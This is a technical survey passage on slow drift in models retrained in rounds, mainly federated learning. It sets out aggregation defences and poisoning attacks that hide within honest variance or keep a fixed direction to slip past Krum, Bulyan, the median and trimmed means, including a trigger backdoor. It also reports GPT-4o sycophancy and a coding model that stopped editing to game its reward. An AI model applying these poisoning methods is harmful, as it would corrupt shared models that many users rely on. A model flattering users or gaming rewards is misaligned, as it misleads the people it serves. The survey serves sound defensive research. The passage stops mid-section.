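# Slow cumulative drift in models that are trained in repeated update rounds

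## Training in rounds, and the checks applied to each round

Slow cumulative drift is a gradual change in a machine-learning model that its operators retrain repeatedly. Each round changes the model only slightly, and the result passes the operators' test for that round. But if the small changes share a direction, a few hundred rounds can take the model far from the original version. Most of what researchers know about the problem comes from distributed training, in which many computers or phones contribute to one model and some may be faulty or hostile. Small changes can add up in much the same way in a chatbot or coding assistant that a company keeps updating from its users' reactions.

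### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on some body of data. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter, and a small move against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the data takes too long, so each step uses a sample, whose gradient differs from the full gradient by chance. This difference is called stochastic noise. Its variance is the average squared distance between the sample gradient and the full gradient, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation, written σ. Larger samples reduce the noise, but slowly. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) note in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that averaging over a batch of examples divides σ by the square root of the batch size,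 so a batch of a hundred examples reduces σ to a tenth of its value for a single example.

Federated learning spreads this work over many devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term for training that leaves the data on people's phones. A server holds the current model, picks a random fraction of the phones and sends them a copy. Each phone computes a change to the model from its own data and returns only that change, its update. The server combines the updates, applies the result and starts again. In the simplest version, phone $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples and returns its gradient $g_k$, and the server moves the parameters from $w_t$ to

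$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. (In the version that McMahan and colleagues recommend, each phone takes many small steps of its own before it reports, which saves communication. The server still takes a weighted average.) One such cycle is an update round, and any phone, machine or user whose data or update feeds into it is a participant.

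Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that a realistic deployment would have ten million phones or more, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round. With ten million phones and 1,000 per round, each phone takes part about once every 10,000 rounds. Nobody labels the data by hand or looks at it before training. A model that predicts the next word learns from the words people actually type, and a model that ranks pictures learns from which photos they delete or share.

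A product that retrains on user interactions goes through a similar cycle. The company releases the current model, collects users' votes, edits and complaints, and uses them to make one change to the model, which it then ships. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the coding-software company Cursor doing this as often as every five hours. Users of such a product cannot submit an arbitrary list of numbers, as a phone controlled by an attacker can, because they supply only behaviour and the company computes the gradient itself. But they can still collectively push the model in the same direction, round after round.

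### Participants that may send anything

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything. The cause may be malice, but Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, also list faulty communication, numerical errors and crashed devices. Theorists usually assume the worst case, in which the Byzantine participants know everyone else's updates and the server's rule, and work together.

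Plain averaging fails against even one of them, and the proof by Blanchard and colleagues takes a line. Suppose the server averages $n$ updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$, and the last participant wants the average to equal some vector $U$ of its own choosing. It sends

$$u_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} u_i$$

and the average is exactly $U$. The same trick works for any fixed set of non-zero weights. So the server needs a different aggregation rule, meaning a different function from the participants' updates to the one change it applies, and researchers have proposed a good many. Five of them recur throughout the literature on drift. Below, $n$ is the number of participants in the round, $f$ the number of Byzantine ones that the server plans for, and $[u]_j$ the entry of update $u$ for parameter $j$.

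**Norm clipping.** The server sets a limit $M$ on the length of an update and scales down anything longer:

$$u_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{u_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert u_i\rVert / M)}$$

Limiting the length of each update catches oversized ones. A participant that wants to replace the shared model with its own has to multiply its update to cancel the averaging, by 30 if there are 30 equal participants, which makes the update unusually long. Sun and colleagues tested the defence on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants a round and an attacker in every round trying to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 was too loose to stop it. Their attacker built its update one round at a time, and they left open whether an attacker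 who planned over many rounds could do better under the same limit.

**Coordinate-wise median.** For each parameter separately, the server takes the middle value:

$$[\mathrm{med}]_j = \mathrm{median}\big([u_1]_j, \dots, [u_n]_j\big)$$

This catches extreme values on any single parameter, however extreme, as long as honest participants are in the majority.

**Trimmed mean.** The server again takes one parameter at a time, drops the largest and the smallest fraction β of the values, and averages the set $U_j$ of those that remain:

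$$[\mathrm{trim}]_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{x \in U_j} x$$

The trimmed mean guards against the same extreme values as the median, provided that β is at least the Byzantine fraction, and it keeps more of the benefit of averaging. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that the trimmed mean reaches the best possible error rate for strongly convex problems, whereas the median matches that rate only when each machine has enough data.

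**Krum.** Here the server compares whole updates. An obvious idea is to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluders can defeat it: one sends something enormous, which drags the centre of the whole group far away, and the other sends that centre. Blanchard and colleagues therefore count only near neighbours. Each update gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

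where $N_i$ holds the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $u_i$, and the server applies the single update with the lowest score. With 100 participants and 10 Byzantine ones, each score sums over 88 neighbours. Krum catches updates that lie far from the crowd, a strategy that goes by the name of distance screening. Its guarantee needs $2f+2<n$ and also needs the noise to be small next to the gradient, which becomes harder to satisfy late in training, when the gradient shrinks.

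**Bulyan.** Distance is a blunt measure when a model has very many parameters. Take a million of them, each with honest noise of σ = 1. Two honest updates then lie about 1,414 apart. An update that looks honest everywhere except on one parameter, where it is off by 50, lies about 1,415 apart from the others, and chance alone produces differences of that size. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, drew attention to this weakness and proposed Bulyan to close it. The server runs Krum (or a similar rule) repeatedly, each time moving the chosen update into a selection set, until the set holds $n-2f$ updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the $n-4f$ selected values closest to their median:

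$$[\mathrm{Bulyan}]_j = \frac{1}{n-4f} \sum_{x \in C_j} x$$

where $C_j$ is the set of those closest values. With 100 participants and 10 Byzantine ones, 80 updates survive the selection and 60 values enter each average. The rule catches a huge entry hidden inside an otherwise ordinary update, and the price is a stricter requirement, $n \ge 4f+3$, so that Byzantine participants must stay below a quarter. It has lasted: *FedGraM* (2025), which puts forward a newer defence, still describes Bulyan in these two steps.

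All five rules start afresh every round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) call such rules memoryless in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. They point out that shuffling the participants' names before each round would not change the model a memoryless rule produces, because the rule never uses the fact that today's update from participant 17 and yesterday's came from the same sender. A test of the finished model can have the same weakness if it compares each new version only with the previous one. If a company dismisses a loss of 0.2 points as noise each time, the model can lose ten points over fifty rounds while passing every test.

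### How a small lean outgrows the noise

The whole subject rests on a piece of elementary statistics. Suppose that in every round one parameter receives a constant push $b$ plus random noise with standard deviation $s$, independent from round to round. After $T$ rounds the pushes sum to $Tb$. The noise grows more slowly, since positive and negative errors partly cancel. Variances of independent errors add, which makes the total variance $Ts^2$ and the standard deviation $s\sqrt{T}$. The ratio of push to noise is therefore

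$$\frac{Tb}{s\sqrt{T}} = \frac{b}{s}\sqrt{T}$$

and it rises without limit, however small $b$ is.

In an example with 100 participants, each honest value on one parameter scatters around the true gradient with standard deviation σ. Ten participants add σ to their honest values, in the same direction every round. This shifts the average by 10/100 of σ, or 0.1σ, which is the same size as the average's standard deviation, σ/√100. The average doesn't look odd in any one round, because an honest average lands at least that far out on that side in about 16% of rounds. The individual updates don't look odd either, since about one honest participant in six is at least σ out on that side.

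After 400 rounds, the shift adds up to 400 × 0.1σ = 40σ, while the noise adds up to √400 × 0.1σ = 2σ. The shift was undetectable in a single round but is now twenty times the size of the noise.

| Rounds | Summed shift | Summed noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1σ | 0.1σ | 1 |
| 25 | 2.5σ | 0.5σ | 5 |
| 100 | 10σ | 1σ | 10 |
| 400 | 40σ | 2σ | 20 |

(To get the actual movement of the parameter, multiply by the learning rate. With a constant learning rate the ratio stays the same.)

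The two quantities that happen to equal 0.1 here also appear in the theory. Yin and colleagues show that, for strongly convex problems, no algorithm can push the error below a level proportional to $\alpha + 1/\sqrt{m}$, where $\alpha$ is the Byzantine fraction and $m$ is the number of machines. They describe $\alpha$ as the bias effect of the Byzantine machines and $1/\sqrt{m}$ as the averaging effect of the normal ones. Adding participants shrinks only the second term, so it does not reduce the bias effect if the same share of participants is biased.

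Replacing the average with a more robust rule, such as the median, would hardly help in this example. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the ten participants shift the median of the hundred values by about 0.09σ a round, with noise of about 0.13σ. After 400 rounds, the accumulated shift is roughly 36σ and the accumulated noise is 2.6σ. The median limits the effect of extreme values, such as a million, but none of the ten sends one. A single participant in a hundred can also cause drift. It shifts the average by 0.01σ a round, a tenth of the noise, so its accumulated shift equals the accumulated noise after 100 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the shift is 100σ and the noise is 10σ.

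These sums ignore the corrective pull of honest training, which in a real run resists the push more strongly as the model moves away from what fits the honest data. They also assume that the same participants push in the same direction throughout, and they describe parameters rather than behaviour. *Layer of Truth* (2025) followed language models of up to 7 billion parameters through continued training on false statements and found that their answers tended to flip abruptly, staying correct for a long time and then switching rapidly to the false answer. With fully poisoned data, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps. Steady change in the parameters can therefore produce no visible change in the answers until they suddenly switch, which makes the trend hard to detect early by asking the model questions.

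### What makes a model lean

Updates can lean in one direction for three main reasons. The reason doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to prevent drift.

The first is an attacker. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, can plant lasting false claims in a language model that learns from such votes.

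Even without an attacker, when every participant is honest and the server's sums are correct, training can reward something slightly different from what its designers wanted. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can favor flattery because people sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other new signals together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. Because this was a single release rather than hundreds of small rounds, it illustrates the faulty incentive better than the slow build-up. Jackson and colleagues report a case closer to drift. Their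 reward did not penalize the model when it wrote no code, so the model began asking questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell until staff noticed and changed the reward.

Ordinary learning can also weaken older behaviour, even when the data are harmless and the reward is right. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) first trained LLaMA2-7B, a small open language model, to refuse harmful requests, then trained it further on 5,000 ordinary maths problems. It then gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of harmful requests. The same procedure gave a rate of 46.4% with programming tasks and only 6.2% with sorting film reviews into positive and negative. For a rough comparison between forgetting and attack, they repeated the runs with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. The rate for maths rose to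 76.7%, which suggests that harmless data accounted for most of the unsafe answers. The rate for film reviews rose from 6.2% to 78.3%, nearly all of it due to the harmful examples.

A model seems to forget more the further its outputs move from those of the original model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting tracks the gap between the two models' output distributions, measured on the new task by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Reinforcement learning, in which the model is trained on its own scored attempts, left a smaller gap than training on worked examples and caused less forgetting for the same gain in skill. This experiment and the one by Alssum and colleagues both studied adaptation to a new task, not an endless series of updates. Still, if forgetting increases with distance from the original model,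 small updates that keep adding to that distance are a reason to expect more forgetting.

Engineers also use "drift" for a different problem, in which the world's data changes. People take up new slang, prices rise, or a software library changes its commands. McMahan and colleagues mention that the data on users' phones changes as people add and delete things, but they hold each phone's data fixed in their experiments. When the world changes, the right answer changes too, and the model should change with it. If the operators stopped training, drift from an attacker, a bad incentive or forgetting would stop, because it enters through the updates, but a model that was out of date would keep getting worse as the world changed.

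## Harmful updates that fit within the normal spread of honest ones

Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan were designed for attackers who send extreme updates, on the assumption that only a large change to the parameters could do serious harm. Baruch and colleagues showed that small changes are enough. In their within-variance attack, several colluding participants report the same error, which is small enough that some honest participants exceed it by chance. The harmful updates stay within the normal spread of honest ones and point in the same direction every round.

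### How large a shift can hide

The colluders start by estimating the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values for each parameter $j$. They don't need to see anyone else's data for this. Each colluder computes an honest update from its own data, and the colluders use the average and spread of these as estimates for the whole group, which works if everyone's data come from the same distribution. All of them then send the same forged update:

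$$[u_{\text{forged}}]_j = \mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

A larger $z$ does more harm but is easier to spot. Baruch and colleagues choose the largest $z$ at which the forged value is still likely to be the median of all the reported values, since a robust rule hardly ever discards the value in the middle. If $m$ of the $n$ participants collude, they fall short of a majority by

$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - m$$

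so they need $s$ honest participants to lie even further out than the forged value. They therefore take the largest $z$ for which

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-s}{n}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations.

In the paper's example, 24 of 50 participants collude. A majority is 26, so $s = 2$. The limit is 48/50 = 0.96, and a table of the normal distribution gives $z = 1.75$. All 24 colluders report the mean plus 1.75σ for every parameter.

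This calculation wrongly treats all 50 participants as honest. Only 26 are, and on average just one of their values will lie above 1.75σ. The version submitted to NeurIPS seems to have corrected this, since one reviewer (NeurIPS reviews, 2019) writes the limit as $(n-m-s)/(n-m)$, which counts only honest participants. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an equivalent formula in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. The limit in the example then becomes 24/26, or about 0.923, and $z$ falls to about 1.43. The chance that at least two honest values lie beyond the forged one rises from roughly 28% to 60%. The correction matters less than these odds suggest, because even if no honest value lies beyond the forged one, the median falls between the two most extreme honest values, so the colluders have still moved it a long way.

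### Why the robust rules let these updates through

In the paper's main test on photographs, about ten of the 51 participants (20%) collude and shift every parameter by 1σ. For so few colluders, the two formulas would give a $z$ of only 0.3 to 0.5, so the forged value is not the median here. The rules still fail, and we can show why with some arithmetic if we assume that the honest values are independent and normally distributed.

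Baruch and colleagues tested a variant of the trimmed mean that keeps the $n-2m$ values nearest the median, in this case 31 of the 51. The ten forged values pull the median to about 0.3σ. All ten are then among the 31 nearest, so the server discards 20 honest values, about 14 of them from the side opposite the attack. The average of the remaining values is off by about 0.5σ. A plain average of all 51 would be off by only 0.2σ, so trimming more than doubles the error.

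Krum can favour forged updates over honest ones because honest updates contain more noise. With $d$ parameters, the squared distance between two honest updates is about $2d\sigma^2$, since both contain noise. A forged update is a mean plus a fixed shift, with almost no noise. Its squared distance from an honest update is about $(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$, which is also $2d\sigma^2$ when $z=1$. The forged updates are identical, so the distance between any two of them is zero. Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours, which gives about $60d\sigma^2$ for a forged update and $78d\sigma^2$ for an honest one. It selects the update with the lowest score, so the server applies a forged update without averaging it with any honest ones.

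Bulyan combines Krum with trimming, so it has the weaknesses of both. If 12 of 51 participants collude, its selection step keeps 27 of the 51 updates. If all 12 forged updates are among them, their share rises from 24% to 44% before trimming starts.

The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. The model was a network with about a million parameters that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The first column of results below comes from the test with 20% colluders and a shift of 1σ. Baruch and colleagues give the damage as a percentage of the original accuracy, which is converted here into approximate accuracies.

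| Rule | Accuracy after 1σ shift | Ordinary accuracy with backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 43% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 33% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 29% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 20% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

Plain averaging did best, as expected from the arithmetic. Krum did worst, losing a third of its accuracy even when only 5% of participants colluded.

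An operator would notice a fall from 60% to 20%. The other two columns show a less noticeable use of the same idea: a backdoor, or hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Here the trigger was a bright square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner, and the attackers wanted the model to assign any image with that square to class 0. They trained their update both to learn the trigger and to stay close to the mean of the honest updates, with a penalty that rose steeply for any parameter more than $z$ standard deviations from that mean. They then brought any parameters still outside that range back within it. With 12 colluders among 51 participants and a $z$ of only 0.2, the backdoor worked on more than 80% of images under all three robust rules. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it worked at least 99.9% of the time and lowered ordinary accuracy by less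 than one percentage point.

Plain averaging resisted this backdoor on the photographs, but it isn't safe, because one huge update can overwhelm it. When the attackers raised $z$ to 1 on the digits and gave the trigger more weight, the backdoor got through averaging every time, and ordinary accuracy was 95.6%.

The experiments were small, and one of the NeurIPS reviewers called them oversimplified. Another asked whether the paper showed anything more than that defences fail when their assumptions don't hold. That is a fair description of the logic, because Krum's guarantee requires the noise to be small relative to the gradient, so the attack disproves no theorem. But the attack shows that this requirement can fail in ordinary training. Honest participants disagree more on harder tasks, which gives an attacker more room to submit harmful updates within the normal spread.

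The attack was much less effective in a setting closer to a product that learns from its users. Wang (2024), in *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank*, trained search-ranking models on simulated clicks from ten participants, one to four of them malicious. Forging updates within the normal spread nearly always did less damage than clicking on irrelevant results. But Wang tested the forged updates only against plain averaging, the rule that dilutes them most, and not against robust rules.

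### Pushing against the gradient

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, found another way past the same rules. The proofs behind the median and Krum limit the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient. For the loss to fall, however, the aggregate also has to point in roughly the right direction. More precisely, its inner product with the true gradient must not be negative:

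$$\langle \nabla F(w),\ \mathrm{Aggr}(u_1,\dots,u_n) \rangle \ge 0$$

Late in training the gradient is small, so an aggregated update can stay within the permitted distance of the true gradient and still point against it. An attack that makes the inner product of the two negative is called inner-product manipulation.

The paper's smallest example has a single parameter. Three honest participants report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers report −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, an honest value with the wrong sign. The paper also proves a general version for when honest participants outnumber attackers by one. With 13 honest participants and 12 attackers, the attackers can make the median point the wrong way on average once the true gradient is below about 0.29σ on every parameter, which eventually happens if the gradient shrinks towards zero.

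The opposite tactic, sending a small false update, works against Krum. The attackers all send $-\epsilon\bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the honest mean and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Because their updates are identical, they are each other's nearest neighbours, and under the conditions of the proof one of them gets the best score. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, training broke down after the attack began at the 100th pass through the data. This took 12 attackers against the median and 11 against Krum. Both numbers are close to half of all participants and are the most that each rule is claimed to tolerate.

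*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes the forged updates from both *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires* as $\bar g + \zeta a$, where $\bar g$ is the average honest update and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the attack. The within-variance attack from *A Little Is Enough* uses $a = -\sigma$, the negative of the vector of standard deviations. Inner-product manipulation, from *Fall of Empires*, uses $a = -\bar g$, so with $\zeta = 1.1$ the forged update is $-0.1\bar g$. The size of the within-variance shift therefore depends on how much honest participants disagree, and the attacker can choose its direction. Inner-product manipulation always pushes against what the honest participants have just learned, so its direction changes whenever theirs does. It can stall or reverse training, but it is poorly suited to steering a model towards a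 chosen destination. The small version has little effect under plain averaging. If a fifth of participants send $-0.1\bar g$, the average is still $0.78\bar g$.

### Keeping the direction constant

A forged update can pass every check in one round and still add little to the drift over many rounds if the next update undoes it.

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured the flipping rate of forged updates, which is the share of parameters on which the update changed sign since the previous round. Random signs would give a rate of 50%. They trained on handwritten digits with the trimmed mean as the defence and tested two earlier attacks. MPAF, which pushes the model towards a randomly chosen one, had a flipping rate above 35% throughout. An attack by Fang and colleagues, which recalculates the most damaging deviation each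 round, flipped only about 10% of signs during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error was high. Its flipping rate then climbed above 40% and stayed there for the last 1,500 rounds or so, and the model recovered. The attackers and the defence were the same throughout, but other things change as training goes on, so this doesn't prove that flipping caused the recovery.

Their own attack, PoisonedFL, avoids the flipping. At the start, the attacker randomly assigns each parameter a fixed direction, up or down. Every malicious participant pushes every parameter in its assigned direction in every round. The attacker adjusts only the size of the push, using the models the server sends out to judge whether earlier pushes got through. Random directions work because a large enough move in a random direction ruins a trained model. The attacker therefore needs no honest data and doesn't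 have to know which defence the server uses.

The main test had 1,200 genuine participants and 240 fake ones. The 20% figure in the paper is the ratio of fake to genuine participants; fake ones made up a sixth of the total. The server sampled 10% of all participants in each round, which on average gave 144 participants, 24 of them fake. The table gives the error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time.

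| Defence | No attack | Within-variance attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging (no defence) | 34.2% | 34.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Norm clipping | 35.0% | 36.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Median | 34.5% | 34.3% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7% | 35.2% | 67.7% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum (averages several Krum choices) | 34.8% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 90.0% |
| FLTrust (compares updates with one from the server's own clean data) | 34.8% | 34.2% | 34.0% | 88.8% |
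| FLAME (filters by clustering) | 37.5% | 35.4% | 37.0% | 80.1% |
| FLCert (several models vote) | 37.9% | 40.0% | 61.6% | 90.0% |
| FLDetector (checks each participant's record) | 34.5% | 37.8% | 34.5% | 90.0% |

Across all five datasets, PoisonedFL reduced the model to random guessing or close to it in 29 of 45 combinations. Its weakest result was against FLAME on a dataset of shopping records, where the error rose from 12.3% to 28.1%. After the attack, more than 90% of the parameters had moved in the direction the attacker picked at the start.

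Sun and colleagues had left open whether planning over many rounds helps an attacker. In this test it helped against norm clipping, because clipping shortens an update without changing its direction, and the shortened updates still add up. MPAF did as much damage as PoisonedFL against clipping on this dataset, but less on the other four.

The within-variance attack did almost nothing, even with access to every genuine participant's update. The small size of its shift may explain this better than cancellation does. With 24 forged updates among 144, the two formulas allow a $z$ of only 0.2 to 0.4, while Baruch and colleagues did the most damage with a $z$ of 1 or more. Cancellation is a less obvious explanation because their recipe already adds a shift of the same sign every round, and Xie, Fang and Gong measured flipping only for the other two attacks. PoisonedFL's updates can fall outside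 the honest spread. They start eight times as long as the model's latest change and shrink only if they seem to be getting filtered out. The attack's success is therefore evidence about constant direction, but not much evidence about how much harm an attacker can do while staying within the normal spread. The attack is also easy to notice, because any test of accuracy would reveal that the model has been reduced to guessing.

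A detector for participants whose signs never change failed to catch a version of the attack that flipped about 8% of its signs at random each round, and that version still ruined the model.

### How many participants an attacker can control

All these experiments let the attacker control a large share of the participants. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that no real attacker could control that many. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean controlling 250 million phones. The paper considers 0.1% realistic for attackers who corrupt the training data on phones and 0.01% for attackers who forge updates directly.

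At those shares, even plain averaging held up fairly well. Corrupted data lowered accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 81.4%, and on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%. Forged updates did more harm at a tenth of the share, lowering accuracy to 73.4% on handwritten characters and 82.9% on CIFAR-10. A robust rule on the server removed that ten-point loss, and with 1% of participants compromised, most settings lost less than one point. Norm clipping protected the model as well as the more elaborate rules did, without lowering ordinary accuracy. Krum, by contrast, reached only 46.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging.

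Xie, Fang and Gong reply that an attacker doesn't have to break into real phones. A laptop can run emulators that imitate Android phones, and each emulated phone can join the training as a participant. PoisonedFL suits these fake participants because it doesn't need honest data, which they lack. Fakes amounting to 5% of the genuine participants were enough to defeat every tested defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. For a service the size of Gboard, though, 5% would mean 50 million fake phones, and the server would have to accept them all.

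Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, doubt that an attack using fake devices would work, because operators can verify that a participant is a real device. They also doubt that an attacker could keep hundreds of thousands of hacked phones in contact without a firewall noticing the traffic. In their scenario, malware infects real phones, and each phone then works alone. It computes an honest update from its own data, adds a harmful direction, and sets the size of that addition using the models it has received so far. They report that this defeated eight defences on six datasets, and that a server with a small trusted dataset could limit the damage.

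XFED removes the need for attackers to communicate, but they still have to infect the phones. Mouri and colleagues cite a requirement of about 20%, or 200,000 phones in a system of a million, the kind of figure that Shejwalkar and colleagues called unrealistic. Coordination over time matters more for slow drift, and it needs no contact between attackers. Mouri and colleagues count attackers as independent even if the malware arrives with the same instructions on every phone, and those instructions could include a fixed direction to follow for months.

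The two sides have not tested the same case. Shejwalkar and colleagues used realistic shares, but their attackers worked out each update from the current model and did not keep to a fixed direction. Xie, Fang and Gong kept the direction fixed but never tested a share below 1%. By the earlier arithmetic, a small share slows drift without stopping it, but honest training could well cancel such a weak push. Only an experiment could show which effect is stronger. All three teams do agree that these attacks are much harder when a few dozen banks or hospitals train a model together, because the organisations verify one another and look after their own systems.

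A newer concern is attackers who cheat only in some rounds. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each malicious participant decides anew every round whether to cheat or behave, partly to earn the server's trust. The number of forged updates then varies from zero to the number of participants the attacker controls, which undermines any rule that assumes a fixed number. If an attacker behaves half the time, the average push is half as large and takes four times as many rounds to stand out from the noise by the same factor, but this delay matters little to a patient attacker.

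The defence requires the server to know at least two participants that are certainly honest. The server projects all the updates onto the two directions in which they vary most, groups the ones that lie close together, and keeps the group around the known honest participants. In tests on digits, photographs and news recommendations, the defence beat those it was compared with at both low and high shares of attackers.

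The within-variance attack is easier to detect with the projection than by checking parameters one at a time. A shift of σ looks ordinary on any single parameter, but if a million parameters all shift by σ, the forged updates lie 1,000σ away from the honest ones along one particular direction. Honest updates differ by only about σ in that direction if their errors are independent, though in real networks the errors are correlated, which narrows the gap. To hide from this check as well, colluders would have to cut their shift to about a thousandth of σ per parameter and rely on the number of rounds to make up the difference.

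## How far small pushes can move a model when each round is judged alone

In the earlier calculations, the shift grew for as long as training lasted because they left out the corrective pull of honest training. That pull grows as the model drifts further, while the push stays the same size, so the two eventually cancel and the drift stops.

### Where the drift stops

The simplest loss that pulls back in this way has one parameter $x$, with its best value at 0:

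$$f(x) = \frac{\mu x^2}{2}$$

The number $\mu$ is the curvature, which sets how steep the sides of this bowl are. The gradient is $\mu x$, so honest participants report $\mu x$ plus noise. Suppose that a fraction $\delta$ of the participants subtract $z\sigma$ from the gradient they report, and that the server averages everything. Apart from noise, the average is $\mu x - \delta z\sigma$. The server moves against the gradient it receives, so the parameter climbs until that average reaches zero, which happens at

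$$x_{\text{rest}} = \frac{\delta z \sigma}{\mu}$$

If a tenth of the participants lean by one standard deviation ($\delta = 0.1$, $z = 1$, $\sigma = 1$), the resting point is 1 for $\mu = 0.1$ and 10 for $\mu = 0.01$. The table shows how far the parameter has moved over time with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Rounds | No pull back | μ = 0.01 (flat) | μ = 0.1 (steep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
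| 1,000 | 10 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.0 |

Over the first hundred rounds, the curvature makes little difference. After that, drift stops in the steep direction but continues in the flat direction, where it ends ten times as far out.

The learning rate doesn't appear in the formula, so a smaller one slows the drift without changing where it ends. Engineers often lower the learning rate towards the end of training so that the model settles. With 100 participants and a learning rate of 0.1, noise makes the parameter wobble around its resting point by about 0.07 in the steep direction and 0.22 in the flat one. Lowering the rate shrinks this wobble but doesn't change the displacement of 1 or 10.

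A robust rule changes the size of the push, but honest training balances it in the same way. The median, which moved by about 0.09σ a round in the earlier example, would give resting points of 0.9 and 9. A small share of attackers reduces the drift more. If one participant in a thousand pushes, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for corrupted data, the parameter stops at 0.01 or 0.1. But it would still reach 10 in a direction with a curvature of 0.0001. Honest training therefore limits the drift in proportion to the push rather than cancelling it, and in very flat directions that limit can be large.

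An attacker who wants to go unnoticed also benefits from flat directions, because moving the parameter by 1 raises the loss by only 0.005 in the flat direction, compared with 0.05 in the steep one. Directions that change a model's behaviour only on inputs absent from honest data should be among the flattest. No photograph in the honest data has a bright square in its corner, for instance, so gradients from that data do almost nothing to undo what the model learns about such squares.

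A real network's loss resembles this bowl only near a minimum. A long enough push could move the model close to a different minimum, and the honest gradients would then hold it there instead of pulling it back.

### A limit on every rule that ignores who sent what

All this assumes a server that averages the updates or takes their median. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a very large class of rules, however sophisticated, cannot reliably detect and remove the lean.

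The class consists of permutation-invariant algorithms, which produce the same model even if someone shuffles the participants' names separately in every round. Memoryless rules such as the median and Krum belong to it because they don't use names. A memoryless rule can fall outside the class if the server has a prior reason to favour a particular source. For example, shuffling the names would change the output of a rule that always followed participant 3. The proof does not cover FLTrust for a similar reason, because that defence relies on the server's own clean data.

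The class also includes rules that use information from earlier rounds. A server may average its own past aggregates, or use centred clipping, which limits how far each update can lie from the previous aggregate. If the server keeps no record of who sent which update, shuffling still doesn't affect the result. When Karimireddy and colleagues ran the within-variance attack on CIFAR-10, centred clipping alone lost a good deal of accuracy, as did the memoryless rules.

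The theorem is as follows. For any permutation-invariant algorithm, there is a training problem with curvature $\mu$ on which the expected error after $t$ rounds is at least

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)] - f(x^\star) \;\ge\; C\,\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $x^\star$ is the best possible parameter value and $C$ is a fixed positive number. Honest updates must be independent and correct on average, with a variance of at most $\sigma^2$. A fraction $\delta$ of the $n$ participants are Byzantine; they are the same ones throughout, and they know everything that the honest participants compute. There must also be enough of them:

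$$\delta n \ge 4(1 + \ln t)$$

The theorem requires at least 32 Byzantine participants for 1,000 rounds and at least 60 for a million. The ten colluders in the main test by Baruch and colleagues would meet this requirement for only four rounds. The theorem therefore applies to large systems, and the small experiments are separate evidence.

### Two cases that look the same

The proof describes two situations that require different models but look identical to the server. An example setting has 1,000 participants, 6% of them Byzantine, and $\sigma = 1$.

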